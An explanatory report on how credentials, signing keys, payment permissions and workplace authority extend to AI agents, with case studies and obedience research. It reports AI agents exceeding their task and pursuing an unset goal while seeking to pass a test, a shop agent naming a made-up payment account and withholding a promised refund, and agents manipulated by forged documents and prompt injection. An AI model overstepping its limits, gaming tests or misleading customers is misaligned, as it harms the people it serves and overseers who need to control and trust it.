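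SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* reaches much the same view. Once the agents could run code, they relied mostly on service credentials, and the remedies are familiar, such as least privilege and short-lived credentials. On this account, the new element was an operator that worked fast and without direction. Schneier on Security compares the incident with the Morris worm, an experiment that escaped onto the early internet in 1988, and asks why nobody has brought charges against OpenAI. Dunagan and colleagues also trace the repeated use of stolen identities back to the Morris worm.

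One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, takes a far more serious view, calling the incident a "major warning shot" and adding that it might be the last. The case for this view is that the agents organised themselves, pursued a goal their operator had not set, and in some cases knew that they were exceeding their task. Better permissions at Hugging Face would have limited the damage but would not have changed this behaviour.

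The engineers are right about how far one credential can reach, but their argument is less useful for judging how often someone will try to exploit it. Hugging Face's decision to give one credential full rights over many clusters would have helped any intruder, and Delinea says that a human could have taken the decisive steps too. Delinea also stresses that each weakness was a known type and that many organisations knowingly live with one or two of them. The hard part used to be finding a sequence that linked such weaknesses across different teams' systems. These sequences existed in 2007, when nearly every machine in the organisation that Dunagan and colleagues studied could have been the starting point for a large intrusion. The skilled labour needed to find one was part of what protected organisations. Agents made about 17,600 recorded actions in four and a half days while looking for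 a way to pass a test. As that kind of search takes less skilled labour, a technician's forgotten session on a sales laptop becomes more dangerous, even if nobody at the company has changed a permission.

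## Signing keys and certificate authorities

Most of the credentials that AI agents found at Hugging Face gave access to a particular system. A signing key lets its holder create new credentials or software that other computers accept as genuine. Google's *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring* explains that organisations use digital signatures to show that documents and software are authentic and to prove the identity of websites.

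### How a digital signature works

Suppose the publisher of the furniture maker's accounting system releases an update. The publisher's computer has already generated two linked numbers. It keeps one of them, the private key, secret. The other is the public key, and the publisher builds it into every copy of its software. The signature then works in four steps:

1. The publisher's computer runs the update through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. Changing a single letter of the file changes the fingerprint.
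2. The computer combines the fingerprint with the private key. The result is the signature, which travels with the update.
3. The furniture maker's computer calculates the fingerprint of the file it has received.
4. It uses the public key to test whether the signature fits that fingerprint, and installs the update only if it does.

RSA, a widely used method, dates from 1977. It depends on the fact that multiplying two prime numbers is easy but recovering the primes from their product is very hard, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*. In a toy version, the publisher picks the primes 3 and 11 and multiplies them to get 33. Its public key is 33 together with the exponent 3, and its private key is the exponent 7. If the update's fingerprint is 4, the publisher calculates 4⁷ = 16,384, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. The customer's computer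 calculates 16³ = 4,096, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the fingerprint. If someone has altered the file so that its fingerprint is 5, the remainder is still 4, so the computer rejects the update.

The publisher chose 7 because 3 × 7 = 21 leaves a remainder of 1 after division by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. Anyone who can split 33 into 3 and 11 can therefore work out the private key. With real keys, the number usually has at least 617 digits, and nobody has publicly shown a way to split one that large.

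Verifying a signature requires the file, the signature and the public key. A match shows only that someone used the private key to sign that file. A forged handwritten signature differs from a real one on close inspection, but a thief with a copy of the private key can make exactly the signature the publisher would have made.

### From the browser's list to a website

A signature is useful only to someone who knows whose public key they are checking it with. A software publisher can build its own key into its product, but a browser can't include a key for every website, so it includes a list of certificate authorities instead. These are organisations whose signatures browsers and other software use to confirm which key belongs to which website or publisher.

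When the furniture maker's finance director opens the bank's website, the bank's server sends her browser a certificate, a small file containing the site's name, its public key, an expiry date and a certificate authority's signature. Authorities usually keep their main key, the root key, offline and sign websites' certificates with an intermediate key. The server therefore also sends a certificate for the intermediate key, signed with the root key. The browser checks both signatures and looks for the root in its built-in list of trusted roots. The server must also sign fresh data to prove that it holds the private key that matches the bank's certificate.

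Browsers normally accept any listed authority's signature for any website. An intruder who controls one of these authorities can therefore get a certificate in the bank's name, however carefully the bank chose its own authority. If the intruder can also divert the director's traffic, they can pose as the bank.

### Stealing a pass and stealing the power to issue passes

The thief who copied the invoice agent's token could make payments of up to €5,000 from one company's account until the token expired. If the bank signs its tokens and the thief steals its signing key instead, the thief can create a token for any customer, with any limit and any expiry date.

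The forged tokens are also harder for the bank to cancel. It has no record of issuing them, so it can't cancel them one by one. It has to stop accepting the key, which cancels every honest customer's token too.

An AI agent can have much of the power of a company's signing key without having a copy of the key. If the agent is allowed to submit files to a system that signs whatever it receives, it can sign as the company for as long as that permission lasts. Customers' computers may keep accepting those files after the company withdraws the permission.

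### DigiNotar, 2011

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority that issued certificates for websites, Dutch government services and electronic signatures with the legal force of handwritten ones. The security company Fox-IT investigated its collapse, and *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) is the final account. An intruder broke into DigiNotar's web servers on 17 June 2011. On 1 July the intruder reached the part of the network that held the certificate servers, and on 10 July issued the first false certificate.

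*DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach*, Fox-IT's interim report (Prins, 2011), states that all eight of DigiNotar's certificate servers were compromised, even though they stood in a highly secured room. The servers belonged to a single Windows domain, so one user name and password gave access to them all, and the password was weak.

DigiNotar noticed the intrusion on 19 July, when a routine daily check found 128 false certificates. By 27 July it had revoked 332 and believed it had contained the breach. Hoogstraaten and colleagues later listed 531 and warned that the list was incomplete. Those 531 certificates contain only 53 different names, although ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, refers to false certificates for hundreds of websites in its *Analysis of ‘Operation Black Tulip’*.

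One certificate that DigiNotar missed covered all of Google's subdomains. The intruder had created it on 10 July, and its serial number did not appear in DigiNotar's records. In August someone used it to pose as Google and intercept or redirect people's traffic. The investigators counted 298,140 affected internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. They call this count a very rough guide to the number of people affected, since several people can share an address and one person can use several addresses.

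The attack came to light in late August because a user in Iran posted on a forum about a warning from the Chrome browser. Chrome had a short built-in list of the authorities that could issue certificates for Google's sites, and DigiNotar was not on it. DigiNotar revoked the certificate on 29 August, 50 days after the intruder made it.

The intruder had also tampered with logs, which DigiNotar kept on the same servers, so nobody could show that any certificate from the affected authorities was genuine. Industry standards therefore required DigiNotar to revoke all of those certificates and software makers to remove the authorities from their lists. DigiNotar went bankrupt that September.

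### Microsoft's consumer key, 2023

Microsoft signs the tokens that let people into their email. In May and June 2023 a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used a stolen Microsoft key to sign its own tokens. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that examined major intrusions, linked the group to China in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The group read the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, among them the US commerce secretary. It took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

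The key should have been useless for this purpose. Microsoft had created it in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021, but the company replaced such keys by hand and stopped doing so that year after the process contributed to a major outage, so the old key still worked. Microsoft had also intended the key only for consumer accounts, but a software flaw let the email service accept tokens signed with it for business and government mailboxes.

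State Department staff discovered the intrusion on 15 June 2023 through an alert they had written. The alert relied on detailed logs that Microsoft supplied at the time only to customers on a more expensive plan. Microsoft's analysts at first assumed that the intruders were stealing genuine tokens, probably from infected computers, and later worked out that the intruders were forging them.

How the group got the key remains unknown. Microsoft suggested in September 2023 that it had leaked in a file saved during a system crash, but corrected this in March 2024 because it had found no such file containing the key. The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable. Microsoft's own description of the key was wrong in practice, because what the key could do depended on what the receiving software checked.

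### Signed malicious software

Operating systems trust signed programs more than unsigned ones, so a signature is valuable to people who write malicious software. The best-known early example is Stuxnet, the worm that damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran. It installed drivers, which are programs that run at a low level in Windows. The drivers carried valid signatures from two Taiwanese hardware makers, Realtek and JMicron, although neither company had written them.

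*W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2011), by Falliere, O Murchu and Chien of the security company Symantec, dates Stuxnet's Realtek signature to 25 January 2010. An antivirus firm in Belarus reported the worm almost five months later, on 17 June. The certificate authority Verisign revoked Realtek's certificate on 16 July. The next day researchers identified a driver with JMicron's signature, so the attackers had a second company's identity to use after the first was revoked.

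In October 2025, Microsoft announced that it had revoked more than 200 certificates that a criminal group, Vanilla Tempest, had used to sign fake Microsoft Teams installers. The installers opened a back door through which the group could deploy ransomware. The group had fraudulently used commercial signing services, including Microsoft's own, rather than stealing from a well-known company. These services check a customer's identity and then sign the customer's programs, so a criminal who passes the check receives real signatures. The signature on a fake installer identified the registered customer who had signed it, but did not show whether the program was safe to run.

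### What the defences leave open

Companies can keep a private key in a hardware security module, a device that signs on request but never releases the key. DigiNotar had one, and its staff activated the keys with smartcards, but the company had no record of when they did so for most of its certificate authorities. Logs show that some servers were signing lists of revoked certificates automatically, which they could do only while a key was active. An intruder with control of such a server could have the module sign false certificates as well. The module still helps because an intruder who loses access to the server can sign nothing more, but it does nothing about certificates already in circulation.

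Certificate transparency exposes certificates that might otherwise go unnoticed. A certificate authority submits each new website certificate to public logs, which return signed receipts, and since 2018 Chrome has rejected new certificates that lack these receipts. A log's operator can add entries but cannot alter old ones without detection. The log's software hashes the certificates in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single hash remains. Changing any certificate would change that final hash. The operator can prove that one certificate is among a million by supplying only 20 hashes, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million.

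If browsers had required such receipts in 2011, DigiNotar's intruder would have had to publish the false Google certificate for browsers to accept it, and Google could have spotted it in July. But the logs only reveal false certificates, and someone has to monitor the logs, which Google does for its own names but a furniture maker probably doesn't. The system also covers website certificates, not login tokens, so it would not have helped detect Storm-0558. And a thief who steals a website's private key can use the site's existing certificate, which is legitimately in the logs.

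Splitting a key among several people prevents any one of them from signing alone. Suppose the key is 7, and someone draws the line y = 7 + 5x, which crosses the vertical axis at 7. Three people each receive one of the points (1, 12), (2, 17) and (3, 22). Any two of them can draw the line and find the 7, but one person alone learns nothing, because a line through a single point can cross the axis at any height. Practical systems use the same idea with very large numbers. In the best of them, each holder produces part of a signature and a computer combines the parts, so the whole key never exists in one place.

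The benefit of splitting a signing key depends on how separate the holders are. If any two of three holders can sign together, and an intruder has an independent 1% chance of compromising each one, the chance of compromising at least two is about 0.03%. If the shares sit on three servers that accept the same administrator password, as DigiNotar's servers did, the chance is close to 1%, as it would be for an unsplit key. Splitting a key also gives no protection if the holders sign requests without checking them.

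Organisations can also limit what a key may sign for. A certificate can restrict an intermediate key to certain website names, or a publisher can use one key for test versions and another for releases. An AI agent given only the test key cannot sign a release. These limits protect only people whose software enforces them. Chrome's short list for Google's sites was a limit of this kind, and it exposed the DigiNotar attack. Microsoft's consumer key was also limited in its purpose and working life, but the company's software mostly did not enforce those limits.

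### Forging a signature without the key

In all these cases, someone got hold of a private key or a system that would sign with it. Research in 2026 raised the possibility of forging signatures mathematically instead, and AI systems did a good part of that research.

In September researchers forged signatures for a 1,024-bit RSA key without obtaining the private key. TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (2026) notes that keys of this length are already deprecated, but that the technique also lowers the estimated security of longer keys in some uses. In November Google DeepMind reported that its AI agents, working with cryptographers, had reduced the computation needed for the forgery. According to Antipov's *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* (2026), the agents repeated the experiment in less than four days, when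 it had originally taken five months. They cut the computation by a factor of 3.5, to the equivalent of 391 years on one processor core. Finding the private key itself would take at least 500,000 years on one core.

Google DeepMind's agents achieved most of the savings through better code and organisation, not a new idea. They also tested the forgery against a software imitation of a signing device, whereas the September team had used real hardware. The forger still needs extensive access to a system that signs with the key, so knowing only the public key is not enough. DeepMind also described a way to make each additional 1,024-bit key about 30 times cheaper to break, but this figure is a calculation and nobody has yet put the method into practice. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure.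 NIST has long disallowed new signatures with 1,024-bit keys, though it still allows people to check old ones.

AI systems have also found weaknesses in newer designs. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. No production system was using it. According to Birch's *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (2026), HAWK had survived two years of expert review, and the model worked largely on its own for about 60 hours. HAWK's designers confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme from NIST's selection process. In *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), a set of tests for language models, some models broke a component of another new signature scheme, AIMer, when that component was used incorrectly. Their attack was simpler than a recent one by human researchers,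 published after the models' training data ended.

*Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that outsiders can easily confirm a result like the one on HAWK by running the code and checking whether it signs real messages. They cannot do this with the most consequential findings so far. On 2 December the US National Security Agency said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in current use, according to PBS News' *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026). Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly stated that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies say that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They have restricted access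 to the findings and are not publishing their methods.

The statement does not identify the algorithms or specify whether the weaknesses would let anyone forge a signature. Browser makers are nevertheless changing which signatures they accept. Chrome will stop trusting ECDSA P-256 certificate authority keys, a common type, on 15 March 2027, according to the security newsletter *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won’t say where* (BagheeraAltered, 2026).

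If an AI system could forge signatures from public information, most of the defences above would fail at once. Locking a private key in hardware or dividing it among five people would not stop a forger who doesn't need the key. Transparency logs would still expose false website certificates, but only while the logs' own signatures remained secure. Replacing a single key would not help, because the weakness would affect every key of the same type. Organisations would have to change the algorithm everywhere they use it. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish doing so in their own systems in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had planned.

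No published method would let an AI system sign as a certificate authority that follows current rules. Vanilla Tempest got its signatures by deceiving the companies that sell them, but an AI agent with a publisher's release permissions could get signatures without deceiving those companies.

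## The right to approve and send payments

A bank acts on a properly authenticated payment instruction much as a computer installs a correctly signed update. But a payment usually goes through more parties, and a bank can sometimes recover the money.

### From request to recall

Suppose the furniture maker buys a sanding machine for €4,800. The supplier's invoice is the request, and it contains the amount and account number that everyone later relies on, but it gives nobody the right to pay. The finance director, or an AI agent acting within her limits, then compares the invoice with the order and approves the payment. This is normally the only stage at which anyone asks whether the company owes the money.

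Next, the company instructs its bank. The bank checks the credential, its limit and the account balance, and screens the recipient against sanctions lists. But the instruction it receives may differ from what somebody approved. In *Provable Authority*, Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) describe a supplier's account number that changes after approval, and an approver's screen that doesn't match the file sent to the bank. Their company sells a system for catching such mismatches.

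During settlement, the two banks move the money between them and the supplier's bank credits its customer. Before that, the furniture maker's bank can often cancel the payment. Afterwards it can only ask the supplier's bank for a recall, which works best while the money is still in the account. Instant transfers, which banks in the euro area have had to offer since October 2025, arrive within ten seconds and leave almost no time to cancel. The same EU rules require the sender's bank to check the recipient's name against the account number first. Card payments are easier to undo, because a cardholder can dispute a charge and the card network can take the money back from the merchant.

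### The Bangladesh Bank theft, 2016

Bangladesh's central bank kept dollars at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and sent payment orders for that account over SWIFT, a network that carries payment messages between banks. According to a 2018 U.S. Department of Justice press release, *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber*, hackers used deceptive emails to get into the bank's network and reached the computers connected to SWIFT. In February 2016 they used those computers to send authenticated orders to New York. U.S. prosecutors attribute the theft to a group working for the North Korean government. They charged one alleged member in 2018 and two more in an indictment unsealed in 2021.

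The hackers requested 35 transfers totaling about $951 million. Bangladesh Bank owed the recipients nothing, and nobody there had approved a payment. The hackers had skipped both stages and started by sending payment instructions, which the New York Fed could see were correctly authenticated. It carried out five of the transfers, worth a total of $101 million.

In the Bangladesh Bank heist, 30 of the hackers' payment orders, worth about $850 million, were stopped in New York, largely by luck. Reuters reported in July 2016 that orders included the address of a bank branch on Jupiter Street in Manila, and "Jupiter" was also the name of a shipping company under US sanctions. The name triggered a filter meant to enforce sanctions on Iran, and the blocked orders were worth about ten times what the thieves got away with. Cyber Escalation Atlas' *Bangladesh Bank SWIFT Heist* credits a typing error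 with limiting the loss, but that error saved only about $20 million. The hackers had misspelled "Foundation" in the name of a Sri Lankan recipient, and a bank that handled the transfer asked for clarification.

The remaining $81 million reached accounts in the Philippines. The hackers had sent their orders on a Thursday night, just before the weekend in Bangladesh, and the following Monday was a public holiday in the Philippines. By the time anyone there acted on requests to stop the payments, much of the money had left the accounts, and a good part of it went through casinos. ABS-CBN News' *U.S. charges North Korean in Bangladesh central bank, Sony hacks* (2018) describes most of it as unrecoverable. One man with links to the casinos returned just under $10 million, according to Radio Free Asia's *Bangladesh Sues Philippine Bank Over $81 Million Cyber Heist*.

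The hackers had compromised the central bank's own computers, not the SWIFT network, which delivered their messages like any others. SWIFT later introduced a mandatory security programme for its member banks.

### Borrowing a manager's authority

A thief can also persuade someone who holds the credentials to send the payment. In business email compromise, a criminal poses as a manager, supplier or lawyer, often using that person's real email account, and asks an employee to make a payment. If the employee complies, the bank receives the instruction from someone authorized to give it.

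Fraudsters can now use fake video calls as well as email to get payments approved. In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the firm's chief financial officer. The employee suspected fraud until joining a video call on which the chief financial officer and several colleagues seemed to be present. According to Hong Kong police, everyone else on the call was a fake made with AI. The employee made 15 transfers, worth about HK$200 million ($25 million) in total, to five bank accounts, and discovered the fraud only after checking with head office. A second approver on the same call might well have approved the transfers too.

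The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 24,768 complaints of business email compromise in 2025. Losses were $3.05 billion, or about $123,000 per complaint, up from a total of $2.77 billion in 2024. These figures include only cases reported to the FBI. CyberScoop notes that most of the money left by wire transfer, so victims could not simply dispute a card charge.

An FBI team asks banks to freeze stolen money before the thieves move it on. In 2025 it did so in 3,900 cases, across several kinds of fraud, and banks froze $679 million (58%) of the $1.16 billion at stake. A typical victim can expect a much lower success rate, since the team relies on quick reports and the frozen money equaled only about 3% of all losses reported that year.

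In one of those cases, in March 2025, the team had a bank freeze an account that had received $1.3 million from a home buyer in Missouri. The next month, a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. Because the early warning had already alerted the receiving bank to the account, it questioned the transfer, and the city's bank recalled the money.

### How an AI agent gets permission to pay

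Online payment systems are generally designed for a person clicking "buy". Google published its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to let a merchant check what a user has allowed an AI agent to purchase. In April 2026 Google donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops login standards, and released a version for purchases made while the user is away.

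AP2 works through mandates, which are signed statements of what an agent may do. An open mandate sets conditions for a future purchase, and a closed mandate authorises one particular purchase. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes sample mandates for a pair of gold sneakers, which the agent would buy in six steps:

1. The user tells the agent what to buy. The agent drafts an open checkout mandate, which names the shoe and the shop, and an open payment mandate, which allows up to $200 to that shop. Both expire after an hour, and only this agent's key can be used with them.
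2. A "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary code and not by a language model, shows the mandates to the user. The user confirms, perhaps with a fingerprint, and the surface signs them. The user can now leave.
3. The agent fills a cart. The shop signs a description of it, including the price of $199.
4. The agent signs a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate. Both contain a hash of the shop's description, so nobody can use them for a different cart.
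5. The agent sends the payment mandates to the company that holds the user's card details. That company checks the amount and the recipient and issues a payment token.
6. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandates to the shop, which checks the cart against the user's conditions. The shop's payment processor confirms that the payment belongs to this cart, then takes the money.

If the user is present at the end, the user approves the finished cart directly and the agent signs nothing.

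AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can currently prevent prompt injection, in which text on a web page or in a message hijacks an AI system. It therefore treats every agent as a possible attacker, and AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires the checks to run in ordinary code. A hijacked agent could still make a poor purchase, but only within the conditions the user signed.

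Those conditions may not match what the user wanted, because the agent drafts them. In the sneaker example, the open mandate gives the shoe's size only in the product code. The title is "SuperShoe Limited Edition Gold", so a user who saw only the title could approve the wrong size, and every later check would pass. Some wishes are also hard to write as conditions. In one example from the documentation, a user wants two concert tickets near the main stage for no more than $1,000. Code can check the price easily, but someone has to decide what counts as near. A merchant that is unsure can require the user to come back and confirm.

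AP2 also allows the agent's provider to sign on the user's behalf. The shop then relies on the provider to have obtained the user's consent properly.

OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol puts the limits in the payment token itself. The sample request in its *Delegate payment* document allows one charge of up to $100, from one merchant, for one checkout session, before an expiry date. The merchant remains responsible for refunds and disputed charges, according to the protocol's *Delegated Payment Spec*.

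Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent with Google as a portable record of what a user approved, which a shop, card network or bank can check for itself. Nishant Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, presents it as the evidence for the permissions that AP2 defines, although it also works with other protocols. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, has recognised shopping agents sign their web requests to help shops tell them from other bots.

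| Scheme | What it proves to the merchant | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| AP2 | The cart and the payment meet signed conditions | Whether the user understood the conditions |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | The token covers this checkout, up to a set amount | Whether the user wanted these goods, since the token's limits don't list any |
| Verifiable Intent | A known user's key is tied to a signed set of limits | Whether the limits express what the user meant |
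| Trusted Agent Protocol | The visitor is an agent that Visa recognises | Whether the agent is following its user's instructions |

None of these schemes would have helped the Arup employee, who intended to make all 15 transfers. The signed records should be most useful after a purchase goes wrong, because they show what the user approved and what the shop offered. The law determines who bears the loss, and AP2 leaves disputes to others to handle.

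### Why a limit on each payment is not enough

The furniture maker's invoice agent can pay up to €5,000 at a time, but nobody has set a limit on the total. A clerk who processes 20 invoices an hour could send out at most €100,000 in that time. An agent that makes one payment a second could send:

3,600 payments × €5,000 = €18 million an hour

The company's account would be empty long before then. Cutting the limit on each payment to €500 would still allow €1.8 million an hour. To keep an hour's loss below €50,000 with a per-payment limit alone, the company would have to set it below €14, which is too little to pay for hinges. A daily total of €50,000 would stop the agent after ten payments of €5,000, however fast it worked. The total also limits how many transfers the company would have to try to recover. The FBI has seen thieves take over an account and send 50 or more payments at once to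 accounts at several banks.

A limit on total spending can fail when the agent sends several payment requests at once. Suppose the agent has spent €46,000 of its €50,000 limit and sends two requests for €4,000 at the same moment. If the software checks both against the €46,000 already spent, it approves both and the total reaches €54,000. With a hundred such requests, the total could reach €446,000. Blackburn and colleagues propose that the system reserve the money for each request before it authorises the payment. The first request would then use up the remaining €4,000, and the system would reject the second.

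AP2 offers both kinds of limit. An "amount range" applies to each payment, while a "budget" applies to the total of all payments under a reusable mandate. For single purchases, the agent is supposed to sign a second purchase under the same mandate only if it has a receipt showing that the first was rejected. AP2 allows payment companies to reject overlapping purchases but doesn't require them to. An agent that ignored the rule might therefore complete two purchases, which is a weakness in a design that treats the agent as a possible attacker.

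### AI systems in charge of a shop

Spending limits also don't make an agent spend well. In spring 2025, in a trial called Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, while people did the physical work. The business's value fell from about $1,000 to less than $800.

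The model's worst purchase was a batch of metal cubes, which it sold for less than it had paid. It ignored a customer who offered $100 for soft drinks that cost $15, and let other customers talk it into discounts. For a while, it told customers to send their money to a payment account it had made up. A spending cap would not have prevented that mistake, because it affected incoming payments.

In December 2025, Anthropic reported on a second phase. Newer models had better records of what each item had cost, and they had to look up prices and delivery times before quoting a customer. Loss-making weeks became rare. Anthropic also added a second AI agent as chief executive to impose some discipline, but that agent approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them.

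That same month *The Wall Street Journal* described its own trial of the system, in which reporters set out to trick the agent. The agent lost hundreds of dollars, gave away most of its stock and bought a PlayStation 5, which it also gave away. When the AI chief executive tried to restore order, a reporter produced forged documents in which the company's board suspended its powers. The agents accepted the forgery, and prices went back to zero.

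Profit is an incomplete measure of how well an agent uses its authority. In February 2026, Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had made more money than earlier models in a simulated vending business, but had also promised a customer a refund and then decided not to send it.

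## Instructions that people follow and offices given to AI systems

A furniture maker's scheduling agent has no signing key and no bank access. In a message, it asks the warehouse to move the oak boards from bay 4 to bay 9 before noon. A worker moves them with a forklift, although the agent has not threatened him and nobody pays him extra.

### Why people accept an order

The German sociologist Max Weber, in *Economy and Society* (1922), defined authority as the probability that a given group of people will obey a command with a given content. In his account, people may regard a command as legitimate because of custom, as with a hereditary chief, or because of the personal magnetism of a prophet or war leader. Modern states and companies rely mostly on what Weber called legal authority, in which people obey an official only because the rules give her post the right to issue that command.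 A tax inspector's post, for example, allows her to demand a company's accounts but not to tell its director where to live.

An AI system could exercise legal authority more easily than other kinds, because legal authority depends so little on who holds the office. Weber assumed that a person would hold it.

Chester Barnard, who ran the New Jersey Bell telephone company, argued in *The Functions of the Executive* (1938) that an order has authority only if the person who receives it accepts it. She will accept it if she understands it, can carry it out, and believes that it fits both the organisation's purpose and her own interests. Few people check every order against these conditions. Barnard imagined ranking all the orders an employee might get by how acceptable she would find them. She would clearly refuse some, hesitate over others, and follow the rest without asking whether they were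 good orders. He called this last group her "zone of indifference". The zone is wider when the rewards of the job greatly exceed its burdens.

Herbert Simon, the political scientist and economist, called this range the "zone of acceptance" in *Administrative Behavior* (1947). Within it, a subordinate stops weighing alternatives and treats the arrival of the order as reason enough to act. Simon later built a mathematical model of employment around the idea. In a simplified version, a worker receives a wage w, and each task x has a cost to him, c(x), in effort and unpleasantness. He accepts in advance any task for which

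c(x) ≤ w

Suppose a worker earns €100 a day and would need at least €60 to spend a day moving boards, €80 to spend it stocktaking and €150 to spend it clearing drains. He will move boards or count stock as told, but the company has to bargain with him over the drains. This arrangement lets the company wait until the morning to decide which task it needs, and the worker gets a steady wage for giving up a choice he doesn't much care about.

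Authority over people is therefore strongest for requests that look ordinary. The message about the oak boards needs no justification because the worker has followed many like it. If the agent told him to load the boards onto a stranger's van at midnight, he would probably ring his supervisor.

This limit applies to each instruction separately, so it can fail when an agent divides a job among several people. An agent could ask one employee to move the boards to the loading bay, another to book a van and a third to print a delivery note. Each request is routine for the person who receives it, and none of the three sees enough to object. A company that relies on its staff to notice something odd therefore needs at least one person who sees the whole job.

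### What the obedience experiments found

Barnard and Simon wrote about ordinary management, but the psychologist Stanley Milgram tested how far people would follow instructions that they found painful to carry out. In his *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963), 40 men from the New Haven area came to a Yale laboratory for what they thought was a study of memory. Each was told to press one of 30 switches, labelled from 15 to 450 volts in steps of 15, whenever a "learner" in the next room gave a wrong answer. The learner was Milgram's accomplice and received no shocks, but at 300 volts he pounded on the wall, and soon afterwards he stopped answering. If the participant hesitated, an experimenter in a grey coat told him to go on, using up to four set phrases of increasing firmness.

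All 40 men went as far as 300 volts, and 26 (65%) went to 450. Yale students who heard a description of the set-up had predicted that about one man in a hundred would reach 450. The small steps probably mattered, since a man who had just given 285 volts had no obvious reason to object to 300.

Milgram's later variations give better evidence of what the experimenter's authority rested on. When the experimenter gave instructions by telephone, only about a fifth of participants went to the end, and some pretended to obey while giving the weakest shocks. When an apparently ordinary man gave the orders, 4 of 20 participants went to the end. When two experimenters disagreed in front of the participant about whether to continue, nobody did.

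Later researchers have questioned what the 65% means. The psychologist Gina Perry, in *Behind the Shock Machine* (2012), used Milgram's recordings to show that the experimenter often went well beyond his four phrases. In 2020 she and three colleagues analysed the participants' questionnaires and found that those who believed the learner was in pain were more likely to refuse. Some of the obedience Milgram measured may therefore have come from people who suspected a trick. Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher offer a different explanation, that people continued because they identified with the scientific project and wanted to help it. On this view, they would have stopped if the experimenter had simply given orders.

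Jerry Burger's *Replicating Milgram* (2009) gives some support to both sides. To spare his participants, Burger stopped at 150 volts, when the learner first demands to be let out. In the version Burger copied, 79% of Milgram's participants who passed that point had continued to the maximum voltage. Burger found that 28 of 40 people (70%) were ready to continue, against 33 of 40 in Milgram's version, a difference small enough to be chance. Watching someone else refuse made little difference, as 19 of another 30 people were still ready to go on. But when Burger and two colleagues later examined the recordings, they found that nobody continued after the fourth phrase, in which the experimenter told them they had no other choice. Of the four phrases, only this one was plainly an order. The psychologist Alan Elms, who had once worked with Milgram, called the replication "obedience lite" because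 most of the anguish in the original came after 150 volts. Burger had also screened out volunteers who might find the experience too stressful.

A hospital study by the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues (1966) tested a situation closer to that of an AI agent that nobody can see. A man calling himself Dr Smith, whom the nurses didn't know, telephoned 22 of them on their wards and asked each to give a patient 20 mg of a drug called Astroten. The label gave a maximum daily dose of 10 mg, and hospital rules barred nurses from taking such orders by phone. Even so, 21 of the 22 prepared the dose and set off to give it before an observer stopped them. The pills were harmless. When the researchers described the situation to 12 other nurses, 10 said they would not have complied.

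Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson got nearly the opposite result in 1977. Their caller used the name of a doctor on the hospital's staff and ordered an excessive dose of Valium, a drug the nurses knew well. The nurses could also talk to colleagues. Of 18 nurses, 16 did not go through with the order. Hofling's nurses had never heard of the drug, so they had little basis for objecting apart from the label. Knowing the task and having a colleague to ask seem to narrow the zone of acceptance considerably, though both studies were small.

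Milgram's participants were less obedient when the experimenter gave instructions by telephone, but Hofling's caller still got nurses to comply. A doctor's phone call about medication was normal on a ward, even where the rules forbade it, while nothing in the Yale participants' lives resembled giving shocks to a stranger. Remote instructions can evidently work well when the recipient's job consists of following instructions like them. Many people who now get their tasks from software have jobs of this kind.

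### Whether people obey machines

Researchers at the University of Manitoba compared obedience to a person and to a robot in 2013, using deliberately tedious work. They asked 27 volunteers to rename computer files by hand and told them they could stop at any time. When volunteers tried to stop, either a person or a small humanoid robot urged them to continue. 86% kept going for the full 80 minutes with the person, compared with 46% with the robot. In a similar comparison published in 2025, Konrad Maj and colleagues in Poland found a smaller gap, 75% with a person and 63% with a robot, although people worked more slowly under the robot. In an earlier Polish experiment modelled on Milgram's, about 90% of participants pressed every switch they were told to, whether a person or a robot was in charge. That study had only 20 people in each group, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

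In all these studies, people had also agreed to take part in university research. Much of the robot's authority may have come from the scientists who put it there, as a new supervisor's authority comes from the company.

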